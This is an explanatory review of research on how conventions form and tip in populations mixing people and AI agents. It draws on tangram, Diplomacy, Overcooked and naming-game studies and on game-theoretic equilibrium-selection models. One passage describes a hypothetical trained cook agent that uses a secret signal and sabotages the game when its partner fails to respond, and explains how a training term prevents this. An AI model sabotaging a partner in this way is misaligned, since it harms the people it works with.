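In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 with different shares of AI agents, all running the Chinese model Qwen2.5-VL. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, and each partner wrote one sentence about the same tangram. They earned more the closer their sentences were in meaning. Nobody had to identify a tangram from a description, so the game rewarded matching descriptions even if they were poor.

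The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity of the descriptions in the last round, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement.

| AI agents in the group of 24 | Agreement at the end | Who moved further towards the other side's first descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | AI agents (not statistically significant) |
| 8 | 0.53 | people |
| 12 | 0.59 | people |
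| 18 | 0.73 | people |

Agreement was lowest when both sides were fairly large. The group with three AI agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agreed on a geometric description full of words like "triangle" and "square". People can therefore adapt to an AI agent's style when most of their partners use it. But people in the group with 18 AI agents were less happy with the result and agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three.

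These figures are shaky. There were only enough participants for one group at each share of AI agents, so some of the differences may come from what happened to catch on in a particular group. The significance tests also treat members of a group as independent, although they had influenced one another for 40 rounds.

### Earlier evidence from games

Researchers met the same problem earlier with game-playing agents trained by self-play. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and write their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess what their allies will do.

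Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It beat top human players at a two-player version of Diplomacy, which has no allies to coordinate with. In the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. A score of 14.3% would mean the lone agent did as well as the others.

| Single agent | The six others | Score of the single agent |
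|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA's 11.0% could reflect a lack of skill as well as unfamiliar conventions. It scored 22.8% among six copies of a weaker agent that imitated people. The games between the two DORAs are stronger evidence that conventions mattered, because the same method produced both agents and each still did badly among copies of the other.

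A year later, some of the same researchers tested DORA with people in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They ran 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Another agent, Diplodocus, whose self-play favoured human-like moves, scored 27% and ranked first. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly did better than DORA.

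Agents trained by self-play alone have also done poorly with people or humanlike agents in the card game Hanabi, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, who cite two studies from 2021.

The most encouraging result comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, prepared an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it on several conventions that clash with one another. Their method creates these one at a time. Each new policy πₙ learns to minimise

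L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + αJ(πₙ, π\*) − βJ_M(πₙ, π\*).

J is the average score of two policies playing together, and π\* is whichever earlier policy works best with the new one. The first term rewards the new policy for playing well with a copy of itself. The second rewards it for playing badly with π\*, which keeps it from being a trivial variation, such as another route to the same pot. α and β weight the second and third terms.

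Without the third term, a cook could learn to put a plate in an odd place as a secret signal, then sabotage the game if its partner did not respond. The third term prevents this by including J_M, the score in games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both pairings and then switch without warning to the cook's own copy as partner. A cook that sabotages such a game lowers its own score.

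The researchers then trained a single agent on all the conventions and tested it with 25 people. Teams served an average of 3.68 dishes with this agent, 2.08 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and 3.25 with an expert human partner.

Most of these people seem to have followed the ordinary self-play agent's convention. Of the eight conventions the researchers used to classify their play, 20 of the 25 people followed this one most. But nobody followed it perfectly, and people complained that the self-play agent got in their way or stood around. The new agent probably did better largely because it could cope when people departed from the convention. However, the classification comes from games with the new agent, and people may have been adapting to that agent.

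### Which explanation fits

The lack of a shared convention best explains the Diplomacy results, especially those of the two DORAs. It probably also explains part of the advantage that AI pairs had over mixed pairs in the tangram game, because copies of one model start out with the same habits. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) created artificial pairs by combining descriptions from GPT-5 agents that had never played together. About 98% of the artificial pairs' turns contained shared wording, the same as for real partners. Among people, real partners shared wording far more often than artificial pairs did.

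GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Shared habits also cannot be the full explanation, since the AI pairs in the tangram experiment began at only 56% and had to learn the rest. Shared habits also don't explain why mixed pairs were still at about 70% after 50 rounds with feedback.

A failure to adapt would explain that better. The main evidence is that GPT-5, when describing figures to a person, was no more likely to keep a description because it had worked, and that GPT-5.2 kept changing successful descriptions of baskets. Language models do adapt in other ways, though. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations the model moved too far towards its users' style, while people adapted to it about as much as they do to other people. Evidently a model can copy someone's style without agreeing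 with them on what a phrase refers to.

Telling a model to adapt may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues instructed the eight AI agents in a group to imitate their partners more, agreement did not rise significantly. Training looks more promising. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, rewarded a model for being understood and penalised it for long messages. It learned to reuse words that had worked and to drop unnecessary ones. Jones and colleagues report that the model also formed conventions with human listeners, although it never had to understand a person's descriptions.

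The argument that people and GPT-5 see the figures differently relies mostly on ruling out other explanations. With the humanlike instructions, GPT-5 wrote short analogies and reused them more after a success, yet mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people. Different perception would explain the remaining gap, but so might an undetected failure to adapt.

Differences in perception are a less natural explanation for the games, where the positions of the pieces or cooks are not open to interpretation. Which side of the road a car is on is not open to interpretation either, though whether a driver who slows down is giving way or just hesitating is more so.

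## Which convention a mixed population settles on

The pairs in the tangram and basket experiments played a few dozen rounds at most. On a road or in a market, people and AI agents would meet for years, and each could adjust to what the rest were doing. Economists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of where such a population ends up. If two conventions are equally good, like driving on the left or the right, the one that starts with more than half of the population usually wins. If one is better, the population can still settle on the worse one because it is safer.

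### A better convention and a safer one

Suppose two drivers meet where two lanes merge. Under convention A, both keep their speed and take turns, each relying on the other to leave a gap. Under convention B, both slow down and look first. The table gives the payoff to the driver whose action is on the left.

| | Other party follows A | Other party follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 4 | 0 |
| Follow B | 3 | 2 |

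The payoffs come from *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026), and the merging lanes are only an illustration. "Both A" is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. "Both B" is also an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. "Both A" is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives everyone the highest payoff.

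Whether A is the better choice for an individual depends on how many others follow it. If a share x of them do, then on average

- following A yields 4x;
- following B yields 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x.

A is better for an individual when 4x > 2 + x, which means that more than 2/3 of the others follow A (x > 2/3). This share is the best-response threshold for A. The threshold for B is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

An individual with no idea what the other party will do might treat both actions as equally likely. With x = ½, A yields 2 and B yields 2.5. B is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when the other party is equally likely to take either action. Equivalently, a lone deviator loses more when everyone else follows B (2) than when everyone else follows A (1).

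A population can be stuck on B even though everyone would prefer A. No driver benefits from starting to merge at speed until two thirds of the others do.

### Agents that adapt and sometimes err

Standard game theory cannot predict which of the two equilibria a population will settle on, because nobody in either one gains by switching alone. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a model that could, and Young separately published another. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys both models and the work that followed them.

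In the model of Kandori and colleagues, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. From time to time an agent reconsiders its action and picks whichever would do best against the population's current behaviour, without trying to forecast what others will do next. With a small probability ε it picks the other action. These errors stand for slips, deliberate experiments, and newcomers who don't know the local history.

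Young's agents know less, because each remembers or hears about only a random sample of recent meetings. Each chooses the best reply to that sample, again with occasional errors. These agents are closer to Lewis's driver, who infers a convention from the cars met so far. In games with two actions, both models lead to the same long-run result.

Counting the errors needed to leave each equilibrium gives that result. In a group of ten, suppose each agent compares A and B against the whole group's current choices, including its own. If six agents choose A, its share is 60%, which is below the threshold, so everyone prefers B, but if seven choose A, its share is 70% and everyone prefers A.

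- If everyone is on B, seven agents must err before the rest want to follow them to A.
- If everyone is on A, four agents must err before the rest want to follow them to B.

Seven independent errors are much less likely than four. If one randomly chosen agent revises at a time, the group spends [(1 − ε)/ε]³ times as long with everyone on B as with everyone on A, where ε is the error rate and the exponent is the difference between seven and four. The ratio is 729 with a 10% error rate and 970,299 with a 1% error rate.

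As errors become rarer, the long-run share of time that the population spends with everyone on B approaches 100%, which makes "everyone on B" stochastically stable. With two actions and a large enough population, the risk-dominant convention is always stochastically stable, because more than half of the population must switch to upset it, while fewer than half must switch to establish it.

### How long the long run is

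With a 1% error rate, the group of ten would make about 1.3 million revisions on average before enough errors coincided to move it from A to B. A group of 100 would need 34 errors to coincide, which would take roughly 10⁴² revisions on average. Even at a billion revisions a second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Stochastic stability therefore predicts little about a large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what such a population does. Weidenholzer gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Even if a better layout exists, independent experiments by typists are very unlikely to lead everyone to switch to it.

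According to Young, conventions typically stay the same for long periods and then shift suddenly. Once enough people have switched, the rest follow quickly. Foot binding, for example, was the norm in China for centuries and disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

Ellison showed that the wait can be much shorter when agents meet only their neighbours. In one example, the agents form a ring, each meeting only the agent on either side, and all start on A. One agent then adopts B by mistake. Its two neighbours now meet A only half the time, so they prefer B. If either of them revises before the first agent changes back, which happens two times out of three, there are two adjacent agents on B. Each has a neighbour on B, so neither has a reason to return to A. The agents on either side of this pair now also meet A only half the time, so they prefer B too, and B spreads around the ring.

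A cannot spread in this way, because an agent with one neighbour on each convention prefers B. At least half the agents would have to err to move the ring from B to A. In a ring of 1,000, that is at least 500 errors, whereas one error can be enough to move the ring from A to B. If each agent meets k neighbours on each side, k adjacent errors are enough to start the spread of B in a ring of any size. The expected wait for B to take over grows like 1/εᵏ as the error rate ε falls.

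People have behaved somewhat as this theory predicts. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Those who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. But those who stayed in fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant one, which one would not predict by counting errors.

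This may be because people who keep meeting the same partners have an incentive to lead by example. The models leave this out, and Young warns that they fit large populations better than small, close-knit groups, where one person can steer the rest. By this reasoning, a person who works with the same AI agent every day is more likely to reach convention A than a driver who meets a different vehicle each time.

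Being able to choose whom to interact with also favours the better convention. In Ely's *Local Conventions*, players choose their neighbourhood as well as their action, and only efficient conventions survive. Instead of copying neighbours who follow B, a player can move to a place where people follow A. According to Weidenholzer, however, players who can't move may get stuck with B while the others follow A. The effect is likely to be weaker on public roads, where drivers can hardly choose whom they meet.

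### When the prediction changes

The count of seven against four assumes that every error is equally likely, but people may experiment more when they are dissatisfied. Suppose agents on B err with probability ε and agents on A, who earn more, err with the smaller probability ε². Leaving B still takes seven errors, with a probability of about ε⁷. Leaving A takes four of the rarer errors, with a probability of about (ε²)⁴ = ε⁸, so A becomes the stochastically stable convention. Weidenholzer reports this objection to the model with universal meetings, and notes that it no longer applies on a large ring, where only B can spread from a few errors.

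Agents that imitate success can also end up on A. Suppose the ten agents meet in random pairs and then copy whoever earned most. If everyone is on B and two agents play A by mistake, they may meet each other. They then earn 4 while everyone else earns 2, and the whole group copies them. To bring the group back to B, at least five agents must play B by mistake, one in every pair, because the members of any pair still on A earn 4 and an agent on B can't earn more than 3. Imitators don't consider how badly A would have done against a different partner, so B's safety doesn't attract them.

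People and AI agents in a mixed population may well decide by different rules. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, found a condition under which this makes no difference. Roughly, a decision rule leans towards B if an agent using it is at least as likely to switch from A to B as it would be to switch from B to A if everyone's choices were reversed. If every agent's rule leans towards B, "everyone on B" is stochastically stable whatever the mixture of rules, even if agents switch between such rules from day to day.

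Newton's result covers many rules, including several kinds of best response, some kinds of imitation, and choices by agents who care about others' payoffs. But it requires all the rules to favour the same convention. If people weigh the risks and so favour B, while AI agents copy the highest earner and favour A, the theorem doesn't determine which convention the population will settle on.

### When a population stays divided

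A split state is a lasting state in which two groups in one population follow different conventions. It cannot exist in the basic model, where meetings are random and everyone has the same threshold, because everyone then faces the same share x of agents on A. If x is above 2/3, agents on B would do better by switching, and if it is below 2/3, agents on A would. At exactly 2/3 nobody has a reason to switch, but if one agent does, those still on the convention it left have a reason to follow.

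This argument assumes that everyone can respond to what they see. An agent with a fixed convention will keep to it even at a loss, and a large enough committed minority of such agents can get everyone else to adopt their convention. Among agents that do respond, a split can last if members of each group mostly meet each other, or if the groups have different thresholds.

Consider meetings first. Suppose everyone reserves a share h of their meetings for their own kind and has the rest at random, and that a minority makes up a share s of the population. A member of the minority then meets its own kind with probability

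h + (1 − h)s.

In the plain matching game, where a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, the minority keeps its convention if this probability is above 1/2. For a minority of 20%, the condition is h + 0.2(1 − h) > 0.5, so h must be above 37.5%. With unequal payoffs, the probability must exceed 2/3 for a minority on A and 1/3 for a minority on B.

| Minority's share of the population | Reserved meetings needed, plain matching game | Needed if the minority follows A | Needed if the minority follows B |
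|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 66.3% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 63.0% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 52.4% | 4.8% |

A small minority needs more reserved meetings than a large one, because its members rarely meet each other by chance. A minority following the better convention also needs many more than one following the safer convention. AI agents that negotiate mainly with other AI agents could easily have enough of these meetings. Automated vehicles spread thinly through ordinary traffic could not, so they would do better by switching conventions if their software allowed it.

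Young describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli in which limiting who could meet whom kept people divided. People in groups of 24 to 96 saw a picture of a face, and in each of 25 rounds they earned a reward if they and their partner gave it the same name. When anyone could meet anyone, one name was dominant by round 10 of a typical run and had displaced all others by round 24. When people were arranged in a virtual ring and met only their four nearest neighbours, five local names had formed by round 10, with contested borders between them.

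In Ellison's model, the safer convention spread all the way around the same kind of ring, because people at a border between conventions prefer the safer one and the border moves. Here all names were equally good, so a person at a border, with two neighbours on each side and a threshold of ½, has no reason to prefer either. The table leaves out borders by assuming that every member of a group has the same mix of meetings.

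### Different attitudes to risk

Mohammadi and colleagues showed that a population can also stay divided when everyone meets everyone and has the same payoffs, if some take risks that others avoid. They used the payoffs in the table above, and described each agent's attitude to risk by a number r. An agent that faces an uncertain payoff Z values it at

V(Z) = (1/r) ln E[e^(rZ)],

where E is the average over the possible payoffs. If r is positive, large payoffs get extra weight and the agent is risk-seeking. If r is negative, small payoffs get extra weight and the agent is risk-averse. At r = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average.

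In their main example, 30% of the agents are strongly risk-seeking and follow A. The other 70% are risk-averse and follow B.

| | Risk-seeking agents | Risk-averse agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk (r) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Best-response threshold for A | 2% | 88% |
| Average payoff from A / from B | 1.2 / 2.3 | 1.2 / 2.3 |
| Value the agent puts on A / on B | 3.4 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 2.3 |

In the population, 30% follow A, which is above one group's threshold and below the other's, so neither group wants to switch. The average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone followed B and 4 if everyone followed A.

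The average loss is tiny compared with everyone following B, but it falls entirely on the risk-seekers. They earn 1.2 on average and could earn 2.3 by switching, but they value the 30% chance of a payoff of 4 too highly to switch. The risk-averse agents earn slightly more than they would if everyone followed B. The larger loss is that nobody reliably gets the payoff of 4 that they all prefer.

This split state is also stochastically stable. In a population of 100, three errors are enough to reach it from "everyone on B", but returning takes 28. It takes 13 errors to reach it from "everyone on A", and 58 to go from the split state to A. In a large population, the share p of agents in the group with the lower threshold τ₁ must satisfy

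2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1,

where τ₂ is the other group's threshold. In the example, p can be anything from about 4% to 76%. The condition can be met only if the thresholds differ by more than one half, so mild differences in attitude are not enough.

The condition is not met in the most natural example of a mixed population, which combines cautious humans with machines that maximise their average payoff. A risk-neutral machine has a threshold of 2/3 in this game, so p would have to be above 4/3. A split between such machines and cautious people can still be an equilibrium. For example, if 75% of the population are risk-neutral machines on A, people with a threshold of 88% will stay on B. Errors would eventually end this equilibrium, though in a large population that could take an extremely long time.

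### How many agents to modify

Developers can change an AI agent's attitude to risk more easily than a person's. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore asked how many agents a planner would have to modify, and how strongly, to make "everyone on A" the stochastically stable state. They started with 100 risk-neutral agents, each with a threshold of 2/3.

If the planner raises r to 2, at least 34 agents must change. In a large population, the minimum is just over one third, and making the modified agents even more risk-seeking does not reduce it. If the planner instead adds risk-seeking agents to the original 100, it must add at least 51, because each addition also enlarges the population.

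The change must also be strong enough to bring the modified agents' threshold for A below ½. Otherwise, no number of modified agents is enough. With these payoffs, r must rise above about 0.28. Once r exceeds about 0.57, the threshold falls below 1/3 and a share of just over one third is enough. For r between these two values, the planner has to modify a larger share.

Modifying too few agents can leave the population worse off than modifying none. With r = 2, modifying between 6 and 32 of the 100 agents makes the split state stochastically stable. The average payoff is then below the 2 that everyone received before the planner intervened, though never below about 1.92.

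Modifying 34 agents looks much less effective when time matters. After three errors, the modified agents would move to A, leaving the population split. The rest would then prefer A only after 33 of the other 66 agents had erred, which would practically never happen if errors are rare and independent. The planner succeeds in the long run because leaving A would take 34 errors, one more than reaching it. To reach A reasonably soon, the planner would need to modify close to two thirds of the agents. With 65 modified, two errors by the others would be enough. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no guarantee about time.

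### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Copies of one AI model may make the same error at the same moment, for example because they misread the same road sign or receive the same faulty update. If four members of the earlier group of ten always revise and err together, one shared error can move the whole group from A to B, because those four switch and the rest follow. This move previously required four separate errors. Leaving B takes the shared error and three others, so B is still the stochastically stable convention.

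If seven of the ten are copies, one shared error can switch the group from either convention to the other. The number of errors needed to switch then no longer favours B, and the group may switch back and forth fairly often. A population with many copies can therefore leave a convention, including one that people rely on, much sooner than the waits calculated above suggest.

Agents can revise at the same time without harm as long as they do so independently. Newton proved that his result still holds in that case. But simultaneous revision can cause trouble when every agent responds to the same observation without fail. In a ring where conventions A and B alternate, for example, every agent's two neighbours follow the other convention. If all the agents switch at once, the pattern is reversed and every meeting is still a mismatch, so they keep switching forever. Weidenholzer points out that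 the cycle breaks down as soon as some agents occasionally skip a revision. People do that naturally, but developers may have to build such delays into software.

The models' account of individual errors fits language models better. In one common version, an agent is less likely to err when an error would cost more. Young writes the probability of choosing an action x as

P(x) = e^(bU(x)) / Σ e^(bU(y)),

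where U is the average payoff of an action, the sum runs over all available actions y, and b measures how closely the agent follows its payoffs. In the plain matching game, the difference in payoff between two options equals the difference in their support. The formula then becomes the one that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to nine language models, with b equal to twice their majority force. Those models had no payoffs at all, but they went against the majority mostly when it was narrow, as this version assumes.

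Language models may also favour one option regardless of what other agents choose. Young's framework allows for this by adding a term for personal preference to each agent's payoff. If two conventions coordinate equally well, the population spends e^(bL) times as long with everyone on the first as with everyone on the second, where L is the sum of all the agents' preferences for the first minus the sum for the second. If people are indifferent, each of 100 AI agents has a preference worth 0.05 for the same convention, and b = 1, the population would spend about 150 times as long on that convention as on the other. But a group's choice does not always match the sum of its members' preferences. Flint and colleagues found groups of language models that agreed on the word their members had individually disfavoured.

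AI agents might also make errors that no person would make, and these can reverse the prediction. Suppose one of the ten agents on B does something useless, such as stopping in the merging lane, and that meeting it gives a driver on A a payoff of −20 and a driver on B a payoff of −40. The average payoff from B is now 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 40 = −2.2, and from A it is −0.1 × 20 = −2, so a single error makes everyone prefer A. Weidenholzer uses a similar example to show that adding an action nobody would deliberately choose can change which convention is stochastically stable. Here too, the prediction is more robust when agents meet only their neighbours.

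People and software may know different amounts about past meetings, which matters when a convention divides something between them. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which groups of six people repeatedly bargained with a computer program over 17 units. In each round, every person and the program named a share at the same time, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. The program made the best reply to a sample of eight recent demands 95% of the time and a random demand otherwise. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six people made the same demand for four or more rounds. That demand ranged from 9 to 14 units.

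In some groups every person saw eight of the program's recent demands before choosing, while in others five of the six people saw only two. The better-informed groups demanded about 10% more on average. Young explains that one or two unusually high demands can persuade someone with a small sample to settle for less, while someone with a large sample will treat them as exceptions. A program that remembers every past bargain would have this advantage over people who remember only a few. Gallo did not test that directly, because the program's sample stayed at eight throughout.

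## How large a minority must be to overturn a convention

In the models of the previous section, an agent that errs usually returns to the common convention when it next revises. The group of ten needed seven simultaneous errors to move from B to A. If four of the ten run software that always follows A, three errors among the other six are enough.

A committed minority consists of agents that follow one convention whatever the others do. The critical mass is the size this minority must reach to bring the rest of the population over to its convention. A committed minority permanently changes the behavior that others see, whereas an occasional mistake changes it only briefly.

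AI agents can form such a minority without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a driving policy and then stops updating it, the vehicles that use it will keep to their convention even when this leaves them worse off. Vehicles with the same software also all follow the same alternative, whereas a human minority would have to organise to do so.

Language models that respond to their partners are not committed in this strict sense, but some adapt less than people do. In the tangram groups described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that the AI agents' first descriptions were much more alike than people's. During the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than the AI agents did.

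### A quarter of a human group

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured the critical mass in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Random pairs played the same face-naming game as in Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment, gaining 10 cents for a match and losing 10 cents for a mismatch. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates all began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and never stopped. The participants could not tell who the confederates were.

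In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, more than half of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the new name succeeded only in the group with one extra confederate. However, there were only ten groups, and none had a confederate share between 21% and 25%.

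A quarter is enough because people know only what they have recently seen. Someone who knew exactly what everyone was doing would not switch at that point, since the best-response threshold is one half when two names are equally good. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of the participants' choices by assuming that each person used the name they had seen most often in their last 12 or so meetings.

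Let p be the committed share and b the share of meetings in which a member's partner uses the new name. In a large group, b settles where

b = p + (1 − p)F(b).

F(b) is the probability that the new name makes up most of a member's last 12 meetings, with ties decided by a coin toss. If p is 25%, b also starts at 25%, and 3.4% of the ordinary members happen to have met mostly the new name. They start using it, which raises b to 27.6%. The share of ordinary members using the new name then rises to 5.4%, then 6.8%, and keeps growing until everyone has switched. If p is 20%, the share stops growing at about 2%.

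The threshold in this calculation is 24.2%, the same figure that Centola and colleagues obtained by simulation. It depends heavily on memory. In their simulations, a minority of just over 10% could overturn the convention if members of the population remembered only four meetings, but it took 40% if they remembered 100.

### When payoffs keep a group stuck

The two names in that experiment were equally good. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups that had a reason to change but no committed minority to lead them. In most conditions, 20 people repeatedly met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so every group settled on it. Members' rewards then changed one person at a time, until everyone would earn more from green.

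Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. Going first was therefore expensive. The share of others on green at which switching pays, even for someone who expects to influence nobody, is

T = ½ − ½(g/c),

where g is the extra reward for one's preferred colour and c is the maximum penalty. If g is 40% of c, for example, T is 30%.

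| Condition | Threshold T | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | about 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |

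Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would switch if T was below about 35% and stay on blue if it was higher. The prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. When participants could choose the penalty, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the costs of a transition. Most of these groups stayed on a colour that had become worse for everyone.

T is a best-response threshold, whereas the 25% from the naming experiment is the size of a committed minority, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the naming experiment, confederates took the losses from going first. Here the members had to take those losses themselves, and those who tried tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. The poll worked by changing what members expected of each other, without changing the payoffs.

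### Groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar experiment with language models. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and each group consisted of copies of a single model. The agents played the naming game under much the same rules as in the later study by Flint and colleagues, but with letters of the alphabet as names.

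Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, except that groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

The letters were equally good, but some won far more often than others, partly because individual agents preferred them. When the whole alphabet was available, agents favoured "A" from the start and their groups always settled on it. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members initially did not. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third meeting, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

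The difference came from how the agents responded to failure. An agent that failed to match its partner with M and then with Q returned to M with a probability of 85%, while one that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q with a probability of only 45%. Small differences of this kind made M slightly more common, and later meetings reinforced its lead.

Ashery and colleagues call the letter that usually wins the strong convention and the other one the weak convention. To measure the critical mass, they started each group in full agreement on one letter, filled every agent's memory with successful meetings, and then made some agents always choose the other letter. Overturning the strong convention took a larger minority than overturning the weak one.

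The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The tests with Llama 3 used groups of 48, so 2% is a single agent. In a group of 24, 67% is 16 agents, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weak convention without any committed agents.

The human figure of 25% falls inside this range. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents out of 24, also 25%, overturned a convention among language models. The whole group adopted the minority's convention within 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent. The test doesn't show whether five agents, or one, would have been enough.

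### Where the committed agents are

In all these experiments, anyone could meet anyone. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on fixed networks, where each could meet only its neighbours. The agents responded according to tables that Flint and colleagues had built from four language models. On the most uneven network, half of the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that won in at least half of the runs.

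| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Approximate share of all connections they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 3% | 18% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Least-connected | 35% | 17% |

The last column follows from the numbers of neighbours that Passaro and colleagues report. The three results are almost the same when measured in connections, which suggests that well-connected agents are powerful mainly because they take part in more meetings. If so, the power of a fleet of automated taxis to overturn a convention would depend, like the mismatch rate, on its share of meetings rather than of vehicles.

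For most of the language models, conventions were also easier to overturn in populations on networks than in populations where anyone could meet anyone. An experiment without a network can therefore make a convention look harder to overturn than it is.

Movement can matter even more. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents on grids and on rings with a few long-distance links. Ordinary agents stayed in place and adopted whichever convention was more common among their neighbours, now and in the recent past. Committed agents sometimes swapped places with a neighbour.

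When nobody moved, the minority had to make up about 25% of the population. Even a little movement cut this to roughly 10%. Moving agents sometimes gather around an ordinary agent and convert it, and it then helps convert its neighbours. Longer memories made the population harder to tip, though each extra step of memory had less effect than the one before.

Ordinary agents in this model repeatedly meet the same few neighbours, so a local cluster of converts can sustain itself. Drivers mostly meet strangers, which is closer to the experiments where anyone can meet anyone, so the fact that vehicles move does not imply that 3% of them could change a driving convention.

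### Why the percentages do not carry over

Memory, payoffs, expectations, the choice of convention and the pattern of meetings all change the critical mass. The published percentages also depend on how each study defined success. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the ordinary members had switched by the end of a trial, which lasted 45 rounds on average. For most models, Ashery and colleagues required 95% of recent meetings to succeed within 30 rounds. Shymanski and colleagues set the threshold at half of the whole population, including the committed agents.

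The time limit matters because a small minority may only need longer. In most of the settings Shymanski and colleagues tried, the committed agents eventually won over everyone, and doubling their number cut the time this took to about a third. In Centola and colleagues' model, even the smallest committed minority eventually wins, because the population can leave every state except the one in which everyone uses the new name. Below the critical mass, however, this takes so long that the old name survives in practice.

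### People and bots in the same population

Many models of people and fixed AI agents deal with cooperation, which is a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, used these payoffs for the party whose action is on the left, with r above zero:

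| | Other cooperates | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −r |
| Refuse | 1 + r | 0 |

Refusing gives a payoff r higher in both columns, so adding bots that always cooperate never makes cooperation the better choice. In a coordination game, by contrast, each agent that always follows one convention gives the others more reason to follow it too.

Cooperative bots can still have an effect if people copy one another, because people copy the bots and the bots never copy anyone. In simulations by Si and colleagues, bots raised cooperation when people paid little attention to payoffs when choosing whom to copy. When people nearly always copied whoever earned more, and anyone could meet anyone, the bots could not stop cooperation from collapsing. On a grid, the bots sometimes made cooperation rarer than it was without them.

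Bots that respond to others' behaviour can change the payoffs. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared bots that always cooperate with bots that cooperate only with cooperators. The unconditional bots increased cooperation more when payoffs had little influence on whom people copied, while the selective bots increased it more when that influence was strong.

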